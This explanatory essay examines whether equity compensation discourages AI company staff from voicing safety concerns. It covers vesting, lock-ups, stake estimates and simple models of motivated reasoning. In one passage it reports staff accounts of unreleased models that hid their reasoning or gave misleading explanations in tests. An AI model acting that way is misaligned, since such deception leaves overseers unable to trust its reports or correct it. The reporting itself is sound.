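# Whether company shares give AI employees a reason to stay silent about risk

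## The claim that company shares keep AI staff quiet

The few companies that develop the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pay their researchers and engineers partly in equity, such as shares or options. The value of this equity rises and falls with the price investors put on the company. Some of these employees also think that the systems they build could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction, and that the industry should slow down. A slowdown would probably make the companies, and therefore their employees' equity, worth less. Former staff and outside observers suspect that the people who know most about the danger keep quiet partly because speaking would cost them money.

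### What the claim is

The claim is that staff whose wealth rises with their employer's valuation have a personal reason not to voice concerns that could slow development. *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a short version of the argument. Nearly everyone at an AI company gets a large part of their pay in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to raise the alarm would lose money by raising it. The post proposes paying risk evaluators in cash instead. Commenters disagreed about how many employees this should cover. One thought the group was small, mostly company leaders, safety staff and the testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Another would have felt more comfortable if no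 technical or policy employee held equity.

An employee can have a financial reason to stay quiet and speak anyway, or stay quiet for some unrelated reason. The claim matters only if the money changes what some people say or believe. It could lead employees to withhold a concern after considering what they could lose by voicing it. It could also lead to motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants to be true, usually without noticing. Upton Sinclair described motivated reasoning when he told audiences in his 1934 campaign for governor of California that it is "difficult to get a man to understand something" if "his salary depends upon his not understanding it". O'Toole (2017), in *Quote*, found these words in the San Francisco Chronicle of 11 December 1934, and WIST (2020), a website of quotations, locates them in chapter 20 of Sinclair's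 1935 book about the campaign.

Employees' concerns vary. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024 by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lists risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to loss of control over AI systems and human extinction. Other concerns are closer to daily work, such as a company moving too fast or having weak safeguards. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". The type of concern probably affects how much speaking out would cost shareholders. Anthropic itself warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, as NPR reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change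 that?* (2026), so shareholders would learn little from another employee warning of extinction. A report that the company had skipped a particular test might cost them much more.

An employee may also be silent with one audience and frank with another. According to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), when Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat that his comments were "what we've all been saying", adding "It's just public-facing now". The claim that shares keep staff quiet mainly concerns what they tell managers, the board, regulators and the public, because a complaint among friends does not affect the share price. Reporting a suspected danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company, is whistleblowing. Staff complaints can influence a company even without a regulator. Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*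 that the companies fear their own staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

A commentary published by Brookings, the Washington research institute, argued that employees have less reason than their leaders to push up the share price at all costs, and may be readier to make sacrifices. That argument compares employees with executives, so it leaves open whether staff with shares speak up less than they would without them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the stakes of Anthropic's staff, an estimated $232 billion between 5,300 people, could influence how they approach safety decisions, but the mechanism he described was pressure on the company from outside investors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident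 that its systems were safe. His promise covers the company's conduct and does not address the position of an individual employee with a concern.

A commenter on the LessWrong post favoured cash pay but raised what they considered the strongest objection to it. They argued that when risk evaluators own shares, a warning costs them money, which gives other people more reason to believe it. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone who shares their losses. Another commenter replied that a company should act on the risk estimate itself, regardless of what it cost the person who made it. Both accepted that a warning costs a shareholder money, but they disagreed about whether that cost does any good.

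### Four situations that look the same from outside

An outsider who hears nothing alarming from a company's staff could be looking at any of these:

- An employee withholds a concern. She thinks the safeguards are inadequate and tells nobody who could change them.
- An employee softens a concern in public. Over dinner he puts the chance of disaster at one in ten; on a conference panel he says that the field has "important open problems".
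- An employee leaves without saying why. In June 2024 TIME reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until that spring, had not commented publicly on the events around his departure and that his reasons were unknown.
- An employee sincerely has no concern. She has thought about the danger and considers it small or manageable.

An employee can stay silent about risk by withholding a worry, softening it, or leaving without mentioning it. An employee who has no concern is not staying silent in this sense. People also leave for better jobs, so an unexplained departure counts as silence about risk only if a worry lay behind it.

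Shares could contribute to all of these. Through motivated reasoning, they might make a company's staff less worried than the evidence warrants, without anyone hiding a concern. Anonymous reporting channels and legal protection help a person who has something to report, but not one who has talked herself out of the worry. Changing how the company pays her might help.

### How share pay works

Ruth, an invented researcher, joins an AI company whose shares do not trade on any stock exchange. Her offer includes a grant of 4,800 shares, which investors value at $100 each. The shares vest, meaning they become hers, at a rate of 100 a month over four years. There is also a cliff, the minimum time an employee must stay before any equity vests. Ruth's cliff is six months, which Coxon told Axios is also the cliff at Anthropic. If she resigns in month five, she leaves with no shares, as Coxon did after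 four months. In month six she receives 600 shares at once, and after that 100 a month.

Forfeiture includes losing equity by leaving a company, as well as losing equity, or the chance to sell it, through dismissal or by breaking a condition. TIME reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement not to disparage the company to keep the right to sell their shares, until the company dropped the policy in 2024 after the news site Vox wrote about it.

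After a year Ruth owns 1,200 shares but cannot sell them, because an unlisted company's shares have no public market. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that registered its shares for sale to the public, notes this about its main class of stock. Ruth has to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell shares at a set price. Suppose her company holds one that spring but admits only people with two years' service. Her position is then much like that of the former OpenAI researcher whom Fortune (2026) described as trying not to think about his equity, which was fully vested but locked up. The price can also fall while she waits. Fortune (2024) noted that employee equity can end up "underwater" if a start-up has to raise money at a lower valuation. For someone with options, that means paying more to use them than the shares are worth.

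In month eighteen the company lists its shares on a stock exchange at $250 each. Ruth now owns 1,800 shares worth $450,000. She cannot sell most of them because of a lock-up, a period after a listing in which insiders may not sell some or all of their shares. Companies use lock-ups to stop insiders from flooding the market, as Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains, and Anthropic's ends in stages for different groups of holders. Suppose Ruth's company copies the rules for Anthropic's staff described in Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. She may sell 10% of her shares on the first day, so she sells 180 for $45,000 before tax. She may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. From then on she must set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many of Anthropic's staff must wait 60 days after making such a plan before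 they can sell.

On the evening of her first sale, Ruth has $45,000 in cash and a stake of $1,155,000, of which $750,000 has not vested. A public warning could cost her money in two ways. If she resigns or the company dismisses her, she forfeits the unvested part. If the warning lowers the company's value, all her remaining shares lose value too. This price effect would occur even if nobody at the company held the warning against her. She also can't easily sell first and speak afterwards, because the advance plans prevent quick sales and insider-trading law would often forbid them anyway.

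### Other reasons to stay quiet

The thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter put little weight on personal wealth as a reason for silence. They blamed broad confidentiality agreements, which left them free to raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Their only mention of money is a request that companies not retaliate against critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". They also said that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking any rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who had left OpenAI, made the same point to TIME. In American finance, by contrast, whistleblowers have legal protection and can sometimes expect a share of the fine.

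Fear of dismissal and other retaliation is a second explanation, and the signatures fit it well. Six of the thirteen signatories are anonymous, including four of the five who still worked at an AI company. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name. But a dismissed employee loses unvested equity as well as a salary, so someone worried mainly about shares would also have signed anonymously.

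Loyalty works differently, because a loyal employee may think silence is right. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, criticised the letter, arguing that safety work there depended on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences. Belief in the mission can have a similar effect, even on people who talk freely about the danger. Amodei has written that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. An employee who agrees may think a slowdown at her own company would make the world less safe. Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

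Employees can also stay quiet because they doubt their own judgement. The catastrophe they fear is a forecast, and able colleagues with the same information disagree about it, so they may not trust their worry enough to voice it publicly. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the reporters behind The Irish Times article that people had been afraid of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". He is a campaigner describing other people's motives, though the group chats at Anthropic are at least consistent with his account.

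### What one would expect to see

These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about who speaks, when and to whom.

| Cause of silence | What one would expect to see if it mattered |
|---|---|
| Shares | Among people in similar jobs, those with larger unsold stakes speak out less. More people speak after a cliff, a tender offer or the end of a lock-up. If motivated reasoning is at work, staff with little equity also rate the danger higher in private. |
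| Confidentiality agreements | People offer opinions and leave out details. More of them speak when a company releases them from the agreement, whatever their wealth. |
| Fear of dismissal | Current staff stay quiet or anonymous, and former staff speak, including those who still hold large stakes. |
| Loyalty | Staff press their concerns hard inside the company and avoid journalists and regulators. |
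| Belief in the mission | Staff discuss the danger openly and oppose any slowdown that rivals would not join. |
| Doubt about one's judgement | People stay quiet singly, then speak in quick succession once a respected colleague has done so. |

If shares made no difference, the size of a person's stake would not predict whether they spoke up, after accounting for seniority and length of service. Vesting or selling shares would not change who came forward, and staff paid in cash would be as quiet as everyone else.

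Real cases rarely separate the causes this neatly. Axios observed that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had done so after years of work and "presumably" after their stock vested. They might have waited for their shares, or it might have taken them years to become worried. In the days after Coxon's resignation, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published warnings under their own names. Their stakes had not shrunk, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list, so the sudden change looks more like people losing their fear of standing alone. But share values could also explain some of it. Once one warning has reached millions of people, the next does less damage to the company's value, so its author loses less money.

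Some staff do speak out while they have money at risk. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, though nobody had offered him that trade (Hindustan Times, *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*). Coxon has criticised OpenAI while keeping his shares in it (NDTV, *I Like Money, Bro*). These examples show that equity doesn't silence everyone who holds it, but they don't show how many others kept quiet.

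OpenAI's old exit agreement makes it even harder to tell why former employees stayed silent, because it combined two of the causes in one document. Someone who signed it and then said nothing may have wanted the money or may have felt bound by the promise, and would have acted the same way in either case.

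## How much staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have at stake

How much an employee could lose by speaking out depends on the size of her stake and how much of it she has been able to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic keep individual holdings private. Anthropic had to disclose a good deal about its staff's equity when it went public in November 2026, but most of what outsiders know about equity at OpenAI comes from journalists citing unnamed sources.

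Equity was a large part of pay even before the recent rise in valuations. Anthropic's British subsidiary had 43 staff in 2024, and City AM's article *Anthropic* reported from its accounts that they cost £12.3 million in wages and £9.6 million in share-based payments, so equity made up about 44% of the two combined. Anthropic also offered equity to administrative staff. In May 2024 it advertised for an administrative business partner, who would keep executives' calendars and handle their expenses, at a salary of $140,000 to $190,000. The advertisement, which Reuters quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, called equity "a major component of the total compensation". Options that Anthropic granted that year let staff buy shares at an average price of $1.30. At the listing price of $83, someone with 10,000 of those options had a paper gain of $817,000.

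### Selling shares before a listing

OpenAI is still unlisted, and its staff sell shares mainly through tender offers. Current and former employees sold about $7 billion of shares in August 2026, according to Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026) on the German finance site finanzen.net. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) cites a count by the technology news site The Information of at least eight earlier OpenAI sales in five years, which had brought employees more than $9 billion by June 2026. Anthropic, a younger company, held only two such sales before it listed.

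| Sale | Sum | Valuation | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | Outside investors bought the shares |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | Two years' service; the company bought the shares |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors bought the shares |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | $4.66 billion | About $350 billion | Twelve months' service; outside investors bought the shares |
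| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | The company bought the shares with its own money |

The valuations are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's $852 billion includes the $122 billion that investors had put in that spring, while Anthropic's $350 billion excludes the $30 billion it had just raised.

Anthropic's 2025 share sale was small partly because of its limits. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that each person could sell at most 20% of their shares, up to $2 million. Investors lined up $5 billion to $6 billion for the 2026 sale, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. Staff sold less than that, apparently because some preferred to keep their shares. The final sum, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees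 Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) took from the company's filing, works out at $25.91 a share. Anyone who sold at that price in April gave up more than two thirds of what the shares fetched in November.

A researcher who has been at OpenAI since 2021 may have sold shares several times, and she can't lose that money by speaking out. Most of Anthropic's current staff have never had a chance to sell, because they joined too late to meet the twelve-month rule. But an unlisted company decides when to hold a tender offer and who may take part, so anyone still holding shares has some reason to stay on good terms with it. The exit agreement that OpenAI dropped in 2024 relied on this control.

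### When Anthropic's staff may sell

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed, and trading began the next day. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35% once the company publishes its 2026 results, its first since the listing, which Mint expects early in 2027. Financial Express, citing the prospectus, reported that up to 316 million shares became eligible for sale on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the listing price. Nobody has published how many staff sold shares that day.

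The seven founders have to wait longer, generally until late 2027, although they may transfer up to 29% of their holdings from about May. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, reported within a week of the listing that they had filed to sell $1.96 billion of shares. They most likely sold at the listing price and not as the price fell. According to Mint, existing shareholders sold 23.65 million shares as part of the listing itself, which at $83 each also comes to $1.96 billion.

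The advance plans that most employees must use after that are called 10b5-1 plans, after a US securities rule. An employee can make one only during a five-day period around each set of quarterly results, and many of Anthropic's staff must then wait 60 days before selling, twice the legal minimum. Few companies require ordinary staff to use these plans, and most employees of listed companies can sell freely for a few weeks after each set of results. Dong Jing, a journalist at the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, wrote in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例* that only 13% of the companies in the S&P 100 index require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through such plans.

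The plans have staff sell shares on fixed schedules, which reduces the risk that they will trade on inside information, or seem to. Executives can then keep telling all staff things that could move the share price. Amodei gives staff long talks twice a month and writes bluntly on the company's internal chat, and people who knew of the discussions told The Information that Anthropic wanted to keep this openness after listing. The schedules also spread out sales by newly rich employees, which protects the share price.

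The plans matter a great deal to anyone thinking of whistleblowing, though none of these aims has to do with it. Suppose Ruth, the invented researcher, learns in June 2027 that her company skipped a safety test. She can next make a plan when the results come out in early August, so the earliest she could sell is October. Even then she would be in legal difficulty, because US law protects only plans that people make while they have no inside information, and knowing about a skipped test may well count as having it. Whether she speaks in June or in October, her whole remaining stake is exposed to the price effect.

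Ruth would be better off if she had made a plan to sell her shares in May, before she knew about the test. The sales would then go ahead on schedule whatever she said in June, unless her warning pushed the share price below the minimum she had set. An employee who wants to be free to speak would therefore benefit from always having a plan in place. The plans could also lead to more warnings, since staff who hear more from their executives know more that is worth reporting.

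### How much each person holds

NPR's figure of $232 billion for Anthropic's 5,300 employees excludes the seven founders, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026), which valued each founder's shares at $19 billion to $20 billion at the listing price. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) reached about the same total without the founders' shares. It added 1.77 billion staff options to 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees receive once they meet certain conditions, and multiplied the sum by $83 to get $232.5 billion, or about $44 million per employee. If the total had included the founders' shares, only about $92 billion would have remained for everyone else, a mean of about $17 million.

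The $44 million figure is rough. It leaves out the average of $2.91 that staff pay to use each option, which would lower it by about $1 million per person. Some of the options probably belong to former employees, which makes the mean too high, but the total also leaves out shares that staff already own outright, which makes the mean too low. The headcount is more reliable because it comes from the company's filing and gives the number as of 30 September 2026. Most of the smaller headcounts still in circulation are out of date. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024.

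The median holding is probably much lower than the mean. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and 600 more than $100 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The middle employee of 5,300 is about the 2,650th richest, so these figures put the median a little over $10 million. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* counts the 2,800 separately from the 600, which would make the median somewhat higher, perhaps $20 million. The mean is much higher because a few hundred early employees hold most of the equity. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024 that are now worth about $1 billion.

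Sacra, a research firm, estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million in vested equity, at a slightly lower valuation. Both estimates come from models, and Reuters could not verify either, but they are compatible if most staff have vested only a small part of what the company has granted them. This is likely because at least 4,360 of the 5,300 joined after the end of 2024, and none of them could have vested even half of a four-year grant by the time of the listing.

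These sums also change quickly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026) put the mean holding at $59.1 million at the opening price of $111.50. The shares closed that day at $97.17 and were below $83 by the following Tuesday. The mean employee thus lost more than $15 million on paper in under a week, though no colleague had blown the whistle. An employee who has just seen this may worry less about the further fall her own warning might cause, or may feel that she has lost enough already.

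Pledging shares to charity does not entirely remove the incentive to stay silent. Anthropic lets employees who joined before 17 May 2024 pledge up to half their vested shares and matches the pledge three to one. Later recruits can pledge a quarter, which the company matches one to one. An employee who cares about her chosen cause would still want the shares to keep their value, since a lower price means a smaller gift.

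Staff who pledge shares also gain some power over the company. The blogger Zvi explained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they receive special shares with votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they pledge. Together with the founders, they could outvote the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to protect Anthropic's mission. Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees might do this in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more safety tests. Employees with large stakes could therefore weaken safety decisions as well as stay silent about them.

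### What staff lose by leaving

Anthropic's six-month cliff affects only new employees. After the cliff, what an employee would lose by resigning depends on how much of her equity is still unvested. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units have a four-year service requirement, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026).

Until November, the units also could not fully vest before the company went public, however long an employee had served. An employee whose warning delayed the listing would have delayed vesting for herself and her colleagues. That reason for silence disappeared once the shares began to trade.

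According to the filing, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The 1.03 billion restricted stock units, worth about $85 billion at the listing price, had not met their service condition on the day of the listing. If the same proportion of options had vested by then, about $140 billion of the staff's $232 billion, or roughly three fifths, was unvested and could still be forfeited.

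Recent recruits probably have the most to lose by resigning. The average option price of $2.91 suggests that most options were granted when the company was worth far less, so early employees hold much of the vested equity while later ones hold more restricted stock. A recruit from 2025 may have a smaller stake than a colleague from 2022 and still lose more by resigning. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. His business deals in such shares and he was not talking about safety, but his remark fits the idea that unvested equity keeps people in their jobs. It is harder to tell whether unvested equity also keeps them quiet, since an employee can stay and complain.

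OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in protecting newcomers. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was ending its six-month vesting cliff for new employees, partly so that they would take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. An OpenAI recruit who resigned after four months, as Coxon did at Anthropic, would presumably now leave with some equity, but the change makes little difference to someone in her third year.

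### OpenAI's delayed listing and the other developers

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 without setting a date, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had delayed its plans. According to Walter, observers had already taken the August tender offer as a sign that a listing was not close. OpenAI's staff therefore still depend on the company to arrange share sales, at a valuation that investors last set in March. An employee's warning would not affect a daily share price, as it could at Anthropic, but it might lower the price at the next tender offer or delay the listing that many staff are waiting for.

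SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has been publicly traded since June 2026. Like Anthropic, it let most existing shareholders sell in stages, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). The listing reportedly made paper millionaires of about 4,400 of its 22,000 employees, or 20%, compared with Hill's estimate of 96% at Anthropic. SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellites, so a slowdown in AI would hurt its staff less.

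Staff at listed companies like Google and Meta can usually sell vested shares after each set of results, so an employee who sells regularly can have little at risk beyond her unvested shares. The share prices of Google and Meta also depend less on AI, since both companies earn most of their money from advertising. A warning that a Google DeepMind model was dangerous might cost a researcher there a small fraction of what a similar warning would cost someone with an equal stake in Anthropic. Neel Nanda signed the 2024 letter by name while at Google DeepMind, which is consistent with this difference, though he is one person and might have signed anywhere.

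Google's staff are still partly exposed to a slowdown. Google is a major investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing, so trouble at Anthropic would also hurt Google's shareholders.

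## How shares could lead staff to stay silent

Besides forfeiture and the price effect, a large stake could keep an employee quiet in other ways. Colleagues who would also lose money may press her to drop the matter. She may also talk herself out of the worry, so that she has nothing to report. Pay in shares also affects who joins an AI company and who stays, which could leave the company with fewer worried people even if no employee changes her mind.

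### What one person could lose

Forfeiture and the price effect are sums of money, so an employee could in principle weigh them against her reasons for speaking. Let U be her unvested equity and f the chance that speaking costs her that equity, usually because the company dismisses her. Let S be her whole stake, q the amount by which her warning raises the chance that the company slows down, and d the fraction of the company's value that a slowdown would destroy. C stands for the other costs of speaking, such as lost salary, lost friends and legal fees. B is what speaking is worth to her, measured as the most she would pay to have done it. Silence pays when

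f·U + q·d·S + C > B

In another invented example, a researcher called Lena has a stake of $20 million, half of it unvested. She thinks that if she published a warning, there would be a 20% chance that the company would push her out and a 5% chance that it would slow down, and that a slowdown would cut the share price by 10%. Her expected loss from forfeiting unvested shares is then 20% of $10 million, or $2 million. Her expected loss from the lower share price is 5% of 10% of $20 million, or $100,000. The formula double-counts some of the loss, since she can't lose money from a falling price on shares she has already forfeited, but the error is only $10,000.

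Whether $2.1 million is enough to silence Lena depends on how much she values a slowdown. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Suppose Lena feels the same about her $20 million, and thinks a slowdown would improve humanity's chances by two percentage points. The slowdown is then worth $40 million to her, and a 5% chance of causing it is worth $2 million. That is slightly less than $2.1 million, so she does better by staying silent, even before she counts any other drawback of speaking up.

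The price effect has little to do with this result. A slowdown would cost Lena $2 million but be worth $40 million to her, so anyone who shares her view of the danger would accept the fall in share price. If her warning were 6% likely to work, the price effect would rise to $120,000, but B would rise to $2.4 million and she would speak. The chance of dismissal keeps her silent, because she alone bears that risk, whether or not the warning works. The price effect could determine whether someone speaks only if they doubt that a slowdown would do much good.

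Forfeiture also gives Lena a reason to wait. If her remaining equity vests evenly over two years, about $417,000 vests each month, which lowers her expected loss from speaking by about $83,000. After two months that loss would be about $1.93 million, which is less than B. Shares might therefore delay a warning without preventing it, although a new grant would restart the wait. Even a short delay could matter if the company released the model that worried her before she spoke.

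Lena's costs change a great deal with how she speaks.

| Lena's position | f | q | Expected forfeiture | Price effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes under her own name while employed | 20% | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Resigns in order to publish | 100% | 5% | $10 million | $50,000 |
| Talks to a reporter anonymously | 1% | 5% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Has legal protection, and proof that the company skipped a safety test | 2% | 50% | $200,000 | $1 million |
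| Speaks after leaving, with $10 million vested | 0% | 5% | $0 | $50,000 |

With her holdings and a 10% fall in price, the price effect exceeds expected forfeiture only when q is more than five times f. At a 20% risk of dismissal, q would have to be above 100%, which is impossible. The price effect can be the larger of the two when anonymity or the law makes dismissal unlikely and the warning is damaging. For an employee with strong protection and strong evidence, it may be the only large financial reason to stay quiet.

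Anonymity seems to make speaking easier. Days after Anthropic's listing, more than two dozen unnamed sources told Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations in tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Some employees also said they feared their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. Most of the shares held by Anthropic's staff were still unsold that week, so the price effect did not stop everyone exposed to it.

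### How far a warning might move the price

Lena's guess of 10% is plausible. Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and on the next trading day, Monday 14 September 2026, the Philadelphia index of chip makers fell 5.1% and Nvidia fell 3.6%, according to The Korea Times' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell by as much as 13.2%. Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet listed, but they depend on AI more than most of the companies that fell, so their shares might have dropped further.

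Investors were reacting that day to the heads of the leading developers. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both agreed with Amodei, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because of safety concerns. A researcher's warning would probably move the price much less, because she cannot order a slowdown at her company as a chief executive can.

Anthropic's shares offer one weak test of how staff warnings affect share prices. They fell by as much as 7.3%, to $81.28, before the market opened on the morning Axios published its report, according to Gestión's *Anthropic cae bajo el precio de su OPI*. But Nasdaq 100 futures also fell by up to 2.5% that morning, and Anthropic's shares had slipped the day before while most AI-related shares soared. The report might account for at most about five percentage points of the fall, and probably for less. Some investors may even have liked the news,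 since customers might pay for a model that frightens its makers.

### Colleagues with money at risk

Lena's warning has a 5% chance of causing a 10% fall in the share price, an expected loss of 0.5%. That is $100,000 on her own stake and $1.16 billion on the $232 billion that Mint and others estimate Anthropic's staff hold. A person who counted only her own money would ignore almost all of the group's loss.

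Lena's average colleague would expect to lose about $220,000, which is perhaps enough to irritate them but not to make them campaign against her. Each founder would expect to lose about $100 million. The people with the most money at risk from a warning therefore tend to be those with the most power over the career of the person who gives it. Their retaliation would raise f or C for Lena. Even if they do nothing, f may be higher, because it is her own estimate of the risk and she may expect them to retaliate.

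Lena might also stay silent to protect her colleagues' wealth. Suppose she cares about each dollar they lose a hundredth as much as about a dollar of her own. Their expected loss then matters to her as much as losing $11.6 million herself, several times more than forfeiture does. But someone who cares that much about her colleagues' money presumably cares about strangers' lives too, which raises B. Their wealth would keep her quiet mainly if she feels far more loyalty to her colleagues than to everyone else.

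Some colleagues might not object to someone speaking out. The Irish Times reported that after Jacob Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote that he had taken "the group chat public" and added "That's a good thing". Anthropic was then preparing to list its shares, so the employee probably had money at risk. But the people in the chat seem to have already shared Coxon's worries, and he had left, so nobody had any occasion to talk him out of speaking.

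### Talking oneself out of a worry

Lena is already worried when she does her sums. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes how money could stop the worry from forming. It argues that people value a belief both for helping them make good decisions and for being pleasant to hold, and that they trade one off against the other, usually without noticing. An employee who expects to be rich in three years enjoys that prospect today. Evidence that her company is building something dangerous would spoil that enjoyment, so she has a reason to discount the evidence.

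Bénabou and Tirole argue that the temptation grows with the amount a person has invested in something she can't easily sell. Someone who can sell quickly can respond to bad news by selling instead. Unvested and locked-up shares are hard to sell, and Anthropic's advance trading plans make even vested shares slow to sell.

They also expect more distortion where being wrong does the individual little harm. An employee who wrongly decides that a model is safe usually bears almost none of the consequences herself, because her opinion is one of thousands and the company would probably have released the model anyway. But an evaluator whose sign-off decides a release could lose her reputation if it goes badly, so she has a selfish reason to see the danger clearly.

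Bénabou and Tirole describe three ways people protect a pleasant belief: they avoid information, explain it away, or treat their own behaviour as evidence. An employee at an AI company might skip the internal report on a model's failures, blame a failure on a badly designed test, or take the fact that she hasn't left as evidence that things aren't that bad. These methods fail when the facts are plain, but a weak excuse is often enough, and one is easy to find when able colleagues disagree about a forecast of catastrophe. Intelligence doesn't offer much protection, since in some experiments the best reasoners were the most skilled at explaining away evidence on politically charged questions.

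Many AI staff talk freely about the danger, which seems to count against this account. But their shares may instead affect a related belief, such as that their own company is the most careful one in the race, or that a slowdown would achieve nothing. Suppose Lena still thinks that AI could kill everyone but comes to believe that a slowdown would improve the odds by one percentage point instead of two. B falls from $2 million to $1 million, and the time she has to wait before speaking is worthwhile grows from two months to more than a year. She could still discuss human extinction with her friends during that time.

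### How denial spreads

An employee's temptation to ignore bad news may also depend on what her colleagues do. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models this mathematically. The members of a group work on a joint project and all see the same news about whether it will succeed. Each can accept bad news and stop working, or dismiss it and carry on. Until the outcome is known, each member feels hope or dread in proportion to what she expects.

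In an example with invented numbers, each member gains 10 if the news is good and everyone works, and loses 5 if the news is bad and everyone works anyway. If everyone stops, nobody gains or loses. A fifth of each member's result depends on her own work and the rest on her colleagues'. The effort of working counts as a loss of 1 to her, and her feelings while she waits are worth 0.18 times the result she expects. Bad news arrives one time in ten.

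Suppose that the news is bad and all her colleagues accept it. If she accepts it too, she stops working and has nothing to hope for or dread. If she convinces herself that the news is good, she enjoys the thought of gaining 10, and that enjoyment is worth 1.8 to her. But she loses 1 by working and another 1 from the results of her work. Her total loss of 2 is greater than 1.8, so she accepts the bad news.

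Now suppose that her colleagues all dismiss the bad news and carry on working, which will cost her 4 whatever she does. If she accepts the news, her dread of that loss makes her feel worse by 0.72. If she dismisses it, she can hope again, though less than before, because she knows that people in her group never admit to bad news. She expects 8.5 on average, which makes her feel better by 1.53. Dismissing the news therefore improves her feelings by 2.25, which is more than the 2 it still costs her, so she joins the others in denial.

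When colleagues' denial makes a person's own prospects worse, the truth becomes harder for her to face, so she is more likely to deny it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". The same people, with the same news and the same money at risk, could therefore all be realistic or all be in denial. The effect reverses when colleagues' persistence helps her even after bad news, as in a sports team that plays on when it is losing. Their optimism then makes the truth easier for her to accept, so denial is less likely to spread.

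The general condition is short. Let p be the chance of good news, H and L each member's result when everyone works after good and bad news, and w the share of her result that depends on colleagues. For some strength of feeling, both realism and denial can last if

(1 − p)(H − L) < w·(−L)

The left side measures how tempting it is to believe in the good case regardless of what others do. The right side measures how much her colleagues' denial harms her. With the numbers above, 1.5 is less than 4, so either state can last. If only a fifth of her result depended on colleagues, the right side would fall to 1, and the condition for either state to last would no longer hold.

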